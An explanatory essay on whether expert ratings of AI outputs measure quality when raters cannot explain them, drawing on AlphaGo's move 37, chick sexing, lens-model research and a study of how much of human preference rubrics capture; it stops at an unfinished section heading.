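# When expert raters cannot say why an AI suggestion is good: what their ratings still measure

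## What an expert rating measures, and four ways a rater can fall short

An expert rating is a judgement of quality by someone who knows the field, such as a reviewer's score for a research proposal or a professional's opinion of a move in a board game. Developers and researchers collect these ratings to find out how good an AI system's outputs are. An output, or suggestion, is anything the system puts forward for judgement, such as an idea, a move, a proof, a design or a text. Raters sometimes score an output highly, or slowly come round to it, without being able to explain why it is good, though readers of a rating tend to assume that the expert knows. The rating then has to be used as a measurement without the explanation that normally comes with it.

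The best-documented case comes from Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, won four of five games against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge, placing its stone diagonally against an opposing one. Shoulder hits are common, but players were then advised against making them on the fifth line, because that lets the opponent take solid territory along the side.

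After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. That number is a model's estimate, not a count of players. AlphaGo included a neural network that DeepMind had trained on 30 million moves from expert games until, as Google's *AlphaGo* reported in January 2016, it could predict the human player's move 57 percent of the time. Michael Redmond, a professional of the top rank (9 dan) who was commentating on the match in English, told the American Go E-Journal that one of the programmers had found the figure for move 37 in the files. According to Redmond, the move was at the edge of AlphaGo's search and became its first choice only when the program worked through the variations. Some 325 points on the board were empty at the time, so a stone placed at random would have landed on that point about thirty times as often as the model's estimate for an expert. If the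 estimate is roughly right, expert training steered players away from the move.

Redmond at first took the move for a transmission error, according to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a blog post by someone who was watching. Then he declined to judge it, telling viewers, "I don't really know if it's a good or bad move" (Daily Herald, *What AlphaGo's sly move says about machine creativity*). His co-host, Chris Garlock, an editor at the American Go E-Journal, said, "I thought it was a mistake." Retellings blur the two men's reactions. In *From games to biology and beyond*, an anniversary essay, DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) writes that the professional commentators initially thought the move was a mistake, but Redmond's recorded words don't go that far. Dean (2026) recalls in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply.

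Right after the game ended, Redmond praised it as a whole, calling it "beautiful" and "innovative", according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016). Lee later said of the move, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 in October 2015, called the move "a moment of inspiration" in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, a text for a 2019 exhibition.

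Very little of this praise contains a reason. Fan Hui observed that the move "goes against all conventional teaching" and that no experienced player would have made it, which explains why the move was surprising but not why it was good. Hassabis came closer when he wrote that, a hundred or so moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. But that describes the move in hindsight and doesn't explain what made the point better than its neighbours at move 37. When a self-described novice asked an online forum for some intuition about the move, in the thread *what was so great about move 37*, one reply pointed him to the commentators' reactions. More detailed analysis came later, when *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* (Garlock, 2016) announced studies of all five games by Fan Hui and two 9-dan professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang.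 They had six months and AlphaGo's own evaluations to work with.

AlphaGo's win does not by itself show that move 37 was good, though it is usually cited as the proof. As Dean points out, Go has fixed rules and a single reward at the end. That reward is for the whole game, not for any one move, and another 174 moves followed this one. The people best placed to explain Lee's loss also disagreed about it. Hassabis calls move 37 "decisive". Redmond, speaking the day after the game, thought Lee had a good chance until the middle game and then played a few slack moves. Yoo Changhyuk, a 9-dan Korean commentator, blamed mistakes that Lee made in overtime. Lee said he had never felt ahead, according to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016).

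Game 4 shows the risk of judging a move by the game's result. Google also put the chance of Lee's move 78 being played at 1 in 10,000. Redmond called it "really brilliant" and credited it with the win. But according to Google's report of the game, commentators also noted that AlphaGo made a mistake on the next move. Nobody can tell from the result alone how much of the win Lee owed to move 78 and how much to AlphaGo's error.

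A different program provided better evidence on move 37. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reviews the game with KataGo, a later Go engine, whose preferred sequence was to make one exchange of moves first and then play the same stone. This tests the move itself, because the engine compares it with the alternatives in the same position. The test is not fully independent, since KataGo, like AlphaGo, learned largely by playing against itself, and the two could share a blind spot. Still, the review supports calling the move good, at or very near the best available, though it does not show that the move won the game.

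### Four abilities

The word "understand" covers at least four things here. The people around that board could have predicted the move, by proposing or expecting it. They could have recognised it as good once they saw it, explained why it was good, or verified that it was good without relying on anyone's impression. They did not predict it. They took some minutes or hours to recognise it as good, and much longer to explain why. They could not verify it until an engine could examine the position afresh.

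Each ability can fail while the other three hold, as some everyday cases show.

- A crossword solver stares at a clue for an hour and gives up. Shown the answer, she sees at once that it is right, can spell out the pun, and can check it against the crossing letters. She has only a prediction failure.
- A tired examiner marks a correct solution wrong because the student used unfamiliar notation. It is the method the examiner would have used himself; he explains it to a class every year and could have checked the result by substituting it back into the equation. This is a recognition failure.
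- A native speaker of English says "big red barn" and winces at "red big barn". She would have produced the first order herself, and a search through a million sentences would bear her out. Asked why it is better, she has nothing to offer beyond "it sounds right". This is an explanation failure.
- An engineer reviews a design for a nuclear waste store that must stay sealed for ten thousand years. The design is the one she expected, she judges it good and she can give her reasons at length. Nobody alive will find out whether it holds.

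The last case is an extreme version of a hard-to-verify task, one where there is no practical way to settle, by a test or an outcome, whether the work is good. Research ideas and long policy documents are often hard to verify, but a proof that a computer can check line by line is not, even when no reader can follow it.

Prediction failure is the most dramatic of the four and the least informative about quality. Nearly all moves that a model of human play gives a 1 in 10,000 chance are terrible. Hassabis wrote in the exhibition text that anyone can be original on a Go board by playing at random, and that a move is creative only if it is also effective. A rater's surprise at an output is therefore no reason to rate it higher or lower.

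Explanation failure takes two forms. A rater may have no reason to give, like the speaker with the barn, who knows that she has none. Another rater may give a fluent reason that has nothing to do with why the output is good. He fails just as completely, though nobody reading his comments would notice. In Go, having no reason to give is respectable. Hassabis says top players often report that they played a move because it "felt right". Psychologists and philosophers call this tacit judgement, which responds to features the judge cannot put into words. Experts in several fields judge well in this way.

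### Reliability and validity

A rating can take several forms. With a rubric, the rater scores an output against a written list of criteria. In a holistic rating, the rater gives one overall score or preference without scoring separate criteria. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two outputs and picks the better one, so nobody has to decide what a 7 out of 10 means. The form matters when raters can't explain their judgements, because a rubric covers only qualities that somebody has already put into words. For example, AlphaGo's move 37 would probably have scored poorly on a rubric based on Go textbooks from 2015.

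The usefulness of ratings in any form depends on two separate properties, reliability and validity. Reliability is how far repeated or independent ratings of the same output agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. Validity is how far the ratings vary with the quality they are supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that reads five kilos for everybody is perfectly repeatable but doesn't measure weight. Researchers can estimate reliability from the ratings alone, but to estimate validity they need something to compare the ratings with. The best comparison is with an outcome, meaning what happens when someone uses or tests the output, recorded without asking a rater for an opinion of it.

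Raw agreement overstates reliability because raters sometimes agree by chance. Suppose two reviewers each accept 80 percent of submissions at random. They will agree on 68 percent (both accept 64 percent, both reject 4 percent). Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for two raters, divides the observed agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the reviewers actually agree on 76 percent of submissions, kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.25. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement, and equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with scales on which a 2 is closer to a 3 than to a 9. Both measures are 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when raters agree less often than expected by chance.

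Individual raters are often unreliable, and the usual remedy is to average several of them. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the result:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater, k is the number of raters, and R is the reliability of their average score. Researchers normally estimate r as the correlation between different raters' scores; raw percentage agreement can't be used instead. With r = 0.25, four raters give R = 1 / 1.75, or 0.57, and twelve give R = 3 / 3.75, or 0.80.

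The formula comes from treating each score as the sum of a part that all raters share and noise private to each rater. If the total variance is scaled to 1, the shared part has variance r and the noise has variance 1 − r. Averaging k raters leaves the shared part unchanged and, if the raters' noise is independent, divides the noise variance by k. R is the shared part's fraction of the average's variance, r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which rearranges into the formula above.

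The shared part in this derivation is whatever the raters have in common, which may include errors as well as quality. They may all have a taste for confident prose, for example, or rely on a rule of thumb they learned from the same teachers. Averaging reduces independent noise but not these shared errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that of the 0.25 that raters share, 0.10 comes from the quality of the output and 0.15 from a shared prejudice unrelated to quality. The correlation between the panel's average and true quality is then the square root of 0.10 / (0.25 + 0.75/k).

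| Raters | Reliability of the average | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.62 |

The average of a hundred raters is almost perfectly reliable, but it still cannot reach a correlation above 0.63. If the shared part of their ratings were entirely prejudice, the reliability column would be the same, but every entry in the last column would be zero.

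Nobody polled a panel of professionals in the minute after move 37. They would probably have agreed with one another rather well, and most would probably have rated the move low, because they had all learned the same theory of the fifth line. Polling more professionals would have made the average rating more precise without correcting it. The same people would have rated ordinary moves very accurately, so a validity figure computed over the whole game could be high even though their ratings failed on the one move that mattered.

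### An argument against unexplained ratings

A sceptic about unexplained ratings can put the case in four steps.

1. A rating measures quality only if it varies with quality.
2. The rater's explanation is the evidence that it does.
3. For some AI outputs, raters can give no correct explanation.
4. So for those outputs there is no evidence that ratings measure quality.

The ratings can still be right if this conclusion holds. Later evidence suggests that the commentators who came to approve of move 37 were right, but if the argument is sound, their approval gave nobody else a reason to think the move was good.

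Step 1 restates what validity means and is hard to dispute. Step 3 is a factual claim, and move 37 makes it plausible that it holds for at least a while. A late explanation helps less than an optimist might think, because a rater scores an output on a particular day, and the score is used whether or not someone works out the reason six months later.

Step 2 looks the weakest at first sight. The conclusion follows only if explanation is the only evidence that ratings track quality, but people often trust unexplained judgements for other reasons, chiefly a record of being right. Beisbart (2026) makes this case for machines in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has produced more than 200 million predictions, and comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction of them are highly accurate. Beisbart suggests that,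 given this record, it seems fair to believe its next prediction, even though people still struggle to see why such systems produce the outputs they do. If a good record is reason to trust an opaque program, it is presumably also reason to trust an expert who says only that a move feels right.

The sceptic can reply that a track record consists of cases somebody checked, and hard-to-verify tasks may have few or none. Any record that does exist mostly covers familiar outputs, while the disputed outputs differ from everything the expert learned on. Whether the expert's skill with familiar outputs carries over to the disputed ones depends on what the expert is responding to when no reason comes to mind.

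## Can a judgement be sound when the judge cannot explain it?

In the second step, the sceptic claims that a rater's explanation is the evidence that the rating tracks quality. The philosopher Michael Polanyi collected cases that seem to contradict this. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), and his first example was recognising a face. Most people can pick out a friend's face among thousands, but hardly anyone can say how. Polanyi also noted that a witness can communicate much of this knowledge by choosing noses and chins from a police picture kit, though he still can't say how he matches them to the ones he remembers.

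In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished several kinds of what Polanyi called tacit knowledge. Somatic, or bodily, tacit knowledge stays unspoken because of how human bodies and brains work. Physicists can write down the rules for balancing a bicycle, and engineers can build a machine that follows them, but no rider thinks fast enough to use them. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people pick it up by living in the group. For example, cycling through city traffic takes a sense of what other road users will tolerate, which differs from town to town and keeps changing. Collins thought science could in principle spell out somatic knowledge, but he saw no way for it to spell out collective knowledge.

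The distinction affects what would make a rater right. A reviewer who senses that her field will find an idea exciting is largely judging other people's opinions, so if ten reviewers share that sense, they are probably correct. Their agreement is much weaker evidence that the idea will work. Collective knowledge of this kind may be common in expert ratings. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, found that the articulability gap, the part of a shared preference that a trained model predicts but written criteria don't, widens as more people take part in the judgement.

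### Chick sexing

Chick sexing is the standard example of a skill that people have but cannot explain. Egg producers want to separate male chicks from female ones on the day they hatch, because males cost money to feed and never lay. The obvious difference, the comb, takes a month to appear. A professional sexer squeezes open the chick's vent, looks at a pinhead-sized bump called the bead for about half a second, and sorts the chick. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that sexers say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide. *Thank God It's Sexy Friday*, from The Last Word on Nothing, repeats a remark Horsey heard from a sexer about a colleague: "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

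The hatcheries had excellent evidence that these people were right. According to Pacific Standard's *The Lucrative Art of Chicken Sexing*, one of the Japanese experts who came to North America to teach the method sorted 1,400 chicks in an hour with 98 percent accuracy. The best anyone in the United States had seen before was about 400 an hour at 85 percent. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) interviewed five professionals who had done the job full-time for an average of 24 years. These professionals put their best accuracy at 99.4 percent, at around 960 birds an hour.

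The sexers reported these figures themselves, but hatcheries kept careful records because pay depended on them. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so anyone who was right less than 97.2 percent of the time would have owed the hatchery money. When colleagues disagreed about a bird, they cut it open to check. The records could miss some mistakes, because a sexer in doubt could call the chick a male, and presumably nobody raised the males to find out. Still, none of this evidence includes a sexer's explanation, which is enough to refute the second step as a general rule.

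For almost two decades, Biederman had looked on and off at a textbook's pictures of chick genitals without seeing what separated the males from the females. He and Shiffrar took the pictures to Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part that mattered in each. They could then see that the male bead bulges outwards, while the female one is flat or hollow. Some of the sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy". When Biederman and Shiffrar showed Carlson a sketch of the two shapes, he agreed that this was the difference.

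They then tested whether the difference could be taught. A group of 36 students and academics with no experience sorted 18 pictures, half of which showed males. Some of the group then read a sheet of instructions, which took about a minute, and sorted the pictures again in a new order. Their accuracy rose from 60.5 percent to 84 percent. The rest tried again without instructions, and their accuracy fell from 59.0 to 54.1 percent. The five professionals scored 72 percent on the same pictures. After the instruction, the novices who received it also tended to get the same pictures wrong as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy across the 18 pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

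A minute's reading does not make anyone a chick sexer. The pictures came from a 1941 article on rare and difficult types. None of the professionals had ever seen a photograph of what they examined at work, where they could also press the bead on a live chick to see how its shape changed. The novices never had to hold a bird. Weighting each picture by how common its type is in real flocks raises the professionals' expected score to 84 percent, which is still far below their record at work. The design also favours the instructions slightly. Biederman and Shiffrar worked out the rule from the same pictures they tested it on, and the two groups of novices came from different universities, so they were not randomly assigned.

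Even with those caveats, the experiment shows that much of the sexers' skill could be put into words, on a single page, once somebody asked where to look. No sexer in the sample could remember seeing even a simple diagram during training. Trainees sorted live birds and an expert checked the results. But the page did not capture all of the skill. The sexers spent years learning unusual types (one counted 45 for each sex, another had heard of more than a thousand), which Biederman and Shiffrar think they recognise by matching them to remembered examples.

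A rater's inability to explain a rating is little evidence that no explanation exists. It may only mean that nobody has yet looked for one in the right place. It also doesn't count against the rating, provided there is a track record like the hatcheries', which hard-to-verify tasks may lack.

### The lens model

Where outcomes do exist, psychologists can measure how much of a person's accuracy the obvious cues account for. The method goes back to Egon Brunswik, who pictured a judge seeing the world through a lens of cues, each of which is only an imperfect guide to the truth. Suppose a reviewer scores a hundred research proposals, and some years later somebody records how well each project turned out. A researcher lists a few cues for every proposal, such as the planned sample size and the amount of pilot data. She then fits two weighted sums of those cues, one that predicts the reviewer's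 scores and one that predicts the outcomes. The lens model equation, in the form that Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, use, splits the reviewer's accuracy in two:

ra = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- ra, achievement, is the correlation between the reviewer's scores and the outcomes.
- Re, predictability, is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum that best predicts them.
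- Rs, consistency, is the correlation between the reviewer's scores and the weighted sum that best predicts those.
- G, matching, is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high when the reviewer gives the cues roughly the weights they deserve.
- C is the correlation between the two sets of leftovers, meaning the part of the scores and the part of the outcomes that the weighted sums fail to predict.

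The equation follows from how regression works. When the scores and the outcomes are each scaled to a variance of 1, their correlation equals their covariance. Regression splits each into a predicted part and a leftover. The standard deviations of these parts are Rs and √(1 − Rs²) for the scores, and Re and √(1 − Re²) for the outcomes. The leftovers are uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the cues, so they are uncorrelated with both predicted parts. The total covariance is therefore the covariance of the two predicted parts, G·Re·Rs, plus the covariance of the two leftovers, which is the equation's second term.

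If G, Re and Rs are all 0.8, the first term is 0.512 and the two square roots multiply to 0.36. The reviewer's achievement is then 0.55 if C is 0.1, and 0.73 if C is 0.6. Two reviewers with these values of C would look identical if we examined only how they use the listed cues, yet one is much better because she responds to something valid that isn't on the list. Unlisted cues can contribute more when the list is poorer. With Re and Rs at 0.5 and G still at 0.8, the listed cues contribute only 0.20, and a C of 0.6 adds another 0.45.

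C is the natural place to look for tacit judgement, but it can be high for other reasons. The reviewer may be responding to something she could name but the researcher left off the list of cues. Or she may use the listed cues in a pattern that a weighted sum can't express, such as caring about sample size only when there is no pilot data. If the "outcome" is really another person's opinion, a high C can also come from shared error. One study of heart failure scored 13 physicians' judgements against those of a single other physician, so any prejudice he shared with them would have counted as accuracy.

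Karelaia and Hogarth gathered lens model statistics from studies that appeared between 1954 and 2006. Their working paper covers 259 judgement tasks, with a mean achievement of 0.55, a mean C of only 0.05 and a median C of zero. The version in Psychological Bulletin, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks, so its averages may differ slightly.

The low average is weaker evidence than it seems, because Karelaia and Hogarth set C to zero where a study did not report it. That was reasonable, since most of these were laboratory tasks in which the experimenter had generated the right answers from the listed cues, so a judge had nothing else to notice. The breakdown is more informative. The last column shows how much higher the correlation with outcomes was for a linear model of each judge's judgements than for the judgements themselves. The model is a formula that applies the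 judge's own weights with perfect consistency.

| Judges or tasks | Number of tasks | Achievement | C | Advantage of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 200 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Some training | 29 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Experts | 27 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Experimenter supplied the cues | 211 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Judges had to find the cues | 40 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Experts do seem to pick up something that the lists miss, but it helps them only a little. With the experts' average Re of 0.74 and Rs of 0.83, a C of 0.17 adds about 0.06 to achievement. That roughly makes up for what experts lose by being inconsistent, which is why the formula hardly beats them. Experts also weren't more accurate than novices overall. They faced less predictable tasks, but Karelaia and Hogarth found no effect of expertise on achievement after allowing for such differences.

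Later work is no more favourable to the experts. In *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) considered only studies without feedback, which they thought were closer to working life. They cited an average C of 0.08 and dropped the term from their analysis because it was too small to matter. Achievement in their 49 tasks averaged 0.39, or 0.45 after they corrected for measurement error and similar problems.

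Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, found that formulas built from judges' own ratings were usually more accurate than the judges, with no clear sign that expertise changed this. The exceptions included ten clinicians who estimated people's IQ from inkblot tests and beat the formulas built from their own ratings by 0.14 to 0.17. Five students given the same task beat theirs by 0.19. The judges must have been using something that the formulas left out, and they didn't need clinical experience to see it.

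This partly answers the sceptic, because researchers can compute achievement without asking raters for reasons. They can also derive a formula from ratings given without explanation and use it to predict outcomes. But the evidence doesn't support much deference to what experts sense beyond the listed cues. On average, what they sense adds a few hundredths to the correlation between judgements and outcomes, in tasks about patients, loans and share prices, where researchers had a fair idea of which cues to list.

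### How well judges know their own weights

A judge can also weigh the listed cues well without knowing what weights she uses. This is tacit judgement too, but it shows up in G. To test how well judges know their own weights, researchers ask them to divide 100 points among the cues by importance, then compare the answers with the weights a regression estimates from their actual judgements. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the early studies in 1971 and found that the two often matched poorly. Judges overrated minor cues and underestimated how heavily they relied on one or two major ones. In a 1972 study of stockbrokers by Slovic and two colleagues, the more experienced brokers tended to describe their own weights less accurately.

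Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty tried an easier test in studies published in 1989 and 1992. They showed students several sets of weights, one of which came from the student's own judgements, and asked each student to find it. Students chose correctly more often than they would have by guessing. As with faces in Polanyi's example, people can recognise a policy that they would struggle to describe. The test is lenient, because a student who remembers only that she cared a lot about one cue can rule out most of the alternatives. But the results suggest that asking experts for their weights partly measures how well they can describe their own judgement.

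If experts misreport how much weight they give to a few cues already named for them, the reasons they give in their own words deserve some suspicion too. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that such reasons are often plausible guesses. This also weakens the sceptic's second step, because a stated reason is evidence that a rating tracks quality only if the reason helped produce the rating.

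Self-knowledge doesn't appear to improve judgement much either. In some of the experiments that Karelaia and Hogarth analysed, researchers told judges how much weight they had been giving each cue, and there was no sign that this helped them learn. Telling them how the cues related to the outcome did help. A rater who wants to get better at judging Go moves would probably gain more from studying Go than from introspection.

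### When to trust an intuition

In most settings nobody has computed a rater's achievement, so the people using the ratings have to guess whether it is likely to be high. Daniel Kahneman, known for studying errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied people such as firefighters whose hunches tend to be good, expected to disagree but largely agreed. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) sets out two conditions for trusting an intuitive judgement. The environment must be regular enough to be predictable, and the person must have had the chance to learn its regularities, which takes long practice with quick and clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein also conclude that the feeling of being right is not a reliable sign of accuracy.

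Chick sexing meets both conditions about as well as any job could. In *Expertise*, Jason Collins (not the sociologist) contrasts chess and poker, which are regular, with the stock market, where prices should already reflect the information in public cues. A regular environment can still be uncertain. A good poker player loses plenty of hands, but good play reliably improves the odds.

Forum AI, a company that sells expert evaluation of AI, cites the two conditions in its white paper *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) to support having experts set the standard for AI outputs. The paper suggests that important tasks in fields such as medical diagnosis, intelligence analysis and legal reasoning may meet both. The claim about feedback is doubtful even for medicine. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that physicians often never learn whether they were right,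 because patients don't come back, go to another doctor, or never get a firm diagnosis.

The sceptic's objection is hardest to answer when an output is unlike anything the expert has met. The first condition can still hold, because it is about the world. Move 37 did not change the rules of Go, and a strange proof is valid or invalid in the same way as an ordinary one. But the expert's cues must also still mean what they used to, and that may depend on who produces the outputs. In proposals written by people, polished prose and a sound grasp of the literature tend to go together, because both take years to acquire. A language model can write polished prose whether or not the idea is any good, so a reviewer who gives polish its old weight now matches the environment less well. In the earlier example, with C at 0.1, a fall in G from 0.8 to 0.4 would cut her achievement from 0.55 to 0.29, and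 rating would feel no different to her.

The second condition fails almost by definition for a new kind of output, because nobody has practised judging it. How quickly experts can get that practice varies widely. A Go player can now check a fifth-line shoulder hit with an engine in seconds. Someone who reviews research ideas may wait years to learn how they turned out, and usually hears only about the funded ones. Seeing a few outcomes won't be enough, either. The chick sexers handled about a million birds a year, whereas judges in the learning experiments that Karelaia and Hogarth collected had about a hundred trials on average, and there was no evidence that simply telling them the outcomes improved their performance.

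The best defence of the experts is that very few outputs are entirely new. Even a proof with a bizarre strategy consists of steps, and a mathematician may have checked thousands like them. Move 37 was a familiar shape in an unfamiliar place. Lecture slides from UC Irvine use the term "fractionated expertise" for the common situation in which a professional has mastered only some of her tasks. According to the slides, auditors, nurses and physicians all appear both on a well-known list of professions whose experts judge well and on the matching list of those whose experts judge badly. On this view, one should identify the parts of an output that fall within the rater's record and trust her unexplained opinion of those.

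This is a good reply, and it may be enough for many outputs, but it works less well when the value lies in how the parts fit together. A player who judged the shape and the line of move 37 separately would have approved of the first and objected to the second, and would have missed that the combination suited that board. The rater may also fail to notice where her record ends. According to the slides, researchers in Klein's tradition think of experts as people who recognise an abnormal situation when they see one, while those in Kahneman's stress how often experts take knowledge that serves one purpose and misapply it to another.

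Biederman and Shiffrar's professional chick sexers never misclassified the most common types of chick, even from photographs. But all five called one female a male, because the angle of her picture made her hollow bead look as if it bulged. A bulge is an excellent cue on a live bird, where a little pressure shows the bead's true shape, but a photograph doesn't allow that test.

Michael Redmond did better by declining to judge AlphaGo's move 37. He had noticed that his track record didn't cover moves like it, and a form that asked only for a score from 1 to 10 would not have let him say so.

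## How much of expert preference can be written down

A rubric lets a rater record more than a single score does, but only about the qualities it lists. In 2026, Spangher and colleagues set out to measure how much rubrics leave out. They gathered 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements of them from seven domains: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academic papers, journalism, fiction and humour.

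They collected judgements that people had already made for their own reasons, rather than asking for new ratings, and turned them into 42 prediction tasks. Some tasks use gatekeepers' decisions, such as whether a conference accepted a paper. Others use the picks of editors and prize juries, or the votes, citations and shares of a whole community. These judgements are more natural than survey answers, but many of the judges are not experts. Of the 317 million judgements, only 16 million are decisions, reviews and votes with an individual record. The rest are totals, such as the number of likes on a tweet.

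For each task, Spangher and colleagues built three predictors of which texts people had preferred. The simplest uses only programs, which check things like whether a code change makes failing tests pass. The second adds rubrics. A language model scores each text on written criteria, such as whether a story reads aloud without stumbles, and a trained model combines the scores. The third, called the "full model", is a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, trained on both the texts and the scores. It can pick up anything in the wording that predicts people's choices, whether or not anybody has a name for it. The articulability gap is how much better the full model predicts those choices than the programs and rubrics do.

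### One task by hand

Spangher and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the predictor gives a random text that people preferred a higher score than a random text that they did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Suppose two preferred stories score 0.9 and 0.4, and three that were not preferred score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The preferred story scores higher in five of the six pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.7), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

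One of the tasks is to predict upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post short stories in reply to a prompt. Programs alone reach an AUC of 0.609, programs and rubrics together reach 0.665, and the full model reaches 0.792. Random guessing would score 0.5, so programs and rubrics together improve on chance by 0.165, and the full model improves on it by 0.292. The articulable share is 0.165 / 0.292, or 57 percent, and the gap is the remaining 43 percent.

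Both figures are shares of what the full model can predict, which is much less than everything that influences readers' votes. Even the full model ranks about one pair in five wrongly. The figures leave out private taste, luck and anything the model failed to learn.

| Task | Programs | Programs and rubrics | Full model | Articulable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News: placed on the homepage | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 95% |
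| Regulation: agency answered the comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Jokes: upvotes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Mathematics: votes for an answer | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Code: project accepted the change | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
| Papers: prize (spotlight or oral slot) | 0.531 | 0.589 | 0.639 | 64% |
| Papers: accepted | not given | 0.668 | 0.777 | 61% |
| Papers: citations | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
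| Stories: upvotes | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |

On average, at least 85 percent of predictable preference can be put into words in coding, mathematics, journalism and law. The figure is between 61 and 85 percent in humour, fiction and peer review. For jokes, criteria about misdirection and shareability contributed most to predicting preferences, although Spangher and colleagues had expected jokes to be among the hardest things to articulate.

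For academic papers, the articulable share is highest for prizes, a little lower for acceptances and lowest for citations. The same order appears across the domains, where the median gap in AUC is 0.022 when experts pick winners, 0.044 for gatekeepers and 0.047 for communities. This is mildly good news for anyone writing a rubric for experts. But prizes are also the hardest of the three to predict, so their 64 percent articulable share is a share of a very small total.

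### Trying to close the gap

A gap could mean that the researchers wrote a poor rubric, so most of their work in the paper tests this possibility. Over repeated rounds, they showed language models the texts that the existing criteria got wrong and had the models propose more criteria. For the stories, the AUC rose from 0.607 with 8 criteria to 0.665 with 144, then levelled off.

To estimate what a longer search would have added, they used a method from ecology called capture–recapture. If a biologist nets fish, marks them and throws them back, and most of the next catch has marks, there are probably few unmarked fish left. In the last round for the stories, 37 percent of the proposed criteria were new. The known criteria, which made up the other 63 percent, had produced a gain of 0.015. If the unknown ones add no more per proposal, they could add at most 0.015 × 0.37 / 0.63, or about 0.009.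 That would bring rubrics to at most 0.674, still far below the full model's 0.792.

This assumes that a search finds the valuable criteria first. Spangher and colleagues tested the assumption by cutting seven of their searches short and checking whether the later gains stayed within the estimate. They report in a footnote that the gains did so at all 30 cut-off points, but their appendix lists only 18 where this held, plus two borderline cases. Most of the failures came early in a search.

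In a second check, the researchers added criteria found by three other published search methods, and the AUC for stories rose to 0.703, well above the supposed ceiling. This raises the estimated articulable share from 57 percent to about 70 percent. Across thirteen tasks, adding the extra criteria and an allowance for undiscovered ones reduces the average gap from 38 percent of predictable preference to 21 percent. Eleven of the thirteen tasks still had a gap of at least 0.01 in AUC.

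Better wording and better judges made less difference. Automatically rewriting the scoring model's instructions added at most 0.05, in peer review, and less on the other tasks. Pooling the scores of seven different judge models added about 0.005 on two tasks. A weak judge can still make the gap look bigger than it is. On upvotes for the same jokes, the rubrics' AUC was 0.752 with the main judge, which has 31 billion parameters, and 0.679 with one of 8 billion. Much larger models now exist and might apply the same criteria better still, although Spangher and colleagues extrapolate that even an ideal judge would add only about 0.03.

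The full model's score may also be too high, because the model can use cues that have nothing to do with quality. Among other tests for such cues, the researchers scrambled the words of each text. If a criterion with a name like "builds tension" still predicts votes on scrambled text, it is responding to length or vocabulary. They also checked whether each criterion still worked among texts of the same length, topic or year. For stories, they listed 70 suspect cues, and removing their influence cut the full model's AUC from 0.792 to 0.737.

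That is still above the rubrics, but the same correction brought the full model down to the rubrics' level or below on ten of thirteen tasks. The correction is harsh, because longer stories can also be better, and it removes the effect of quality along with that of length. Even so, Spangher and colleagues do not count the gap for paper acceptance, one of the ten, as settled. They also leave the gap for prizes open, because their estimate of undiscovered criteria was large enough to account for it. Of the three gaps for academic papers, only the one for citations holds up.

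Even for the stories, posting time and order predict upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, higher than that of the model given their text, presumably because early replies get more readers. Including timing in the comparison shrinks the gap from 0.097 to 0.037, though it stays between 0.057 and 0.089 among stories posted at similar points in a thread. The original 43 percent is therefore probably too high, but no test reduced it to zero.

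### What the criteria missed

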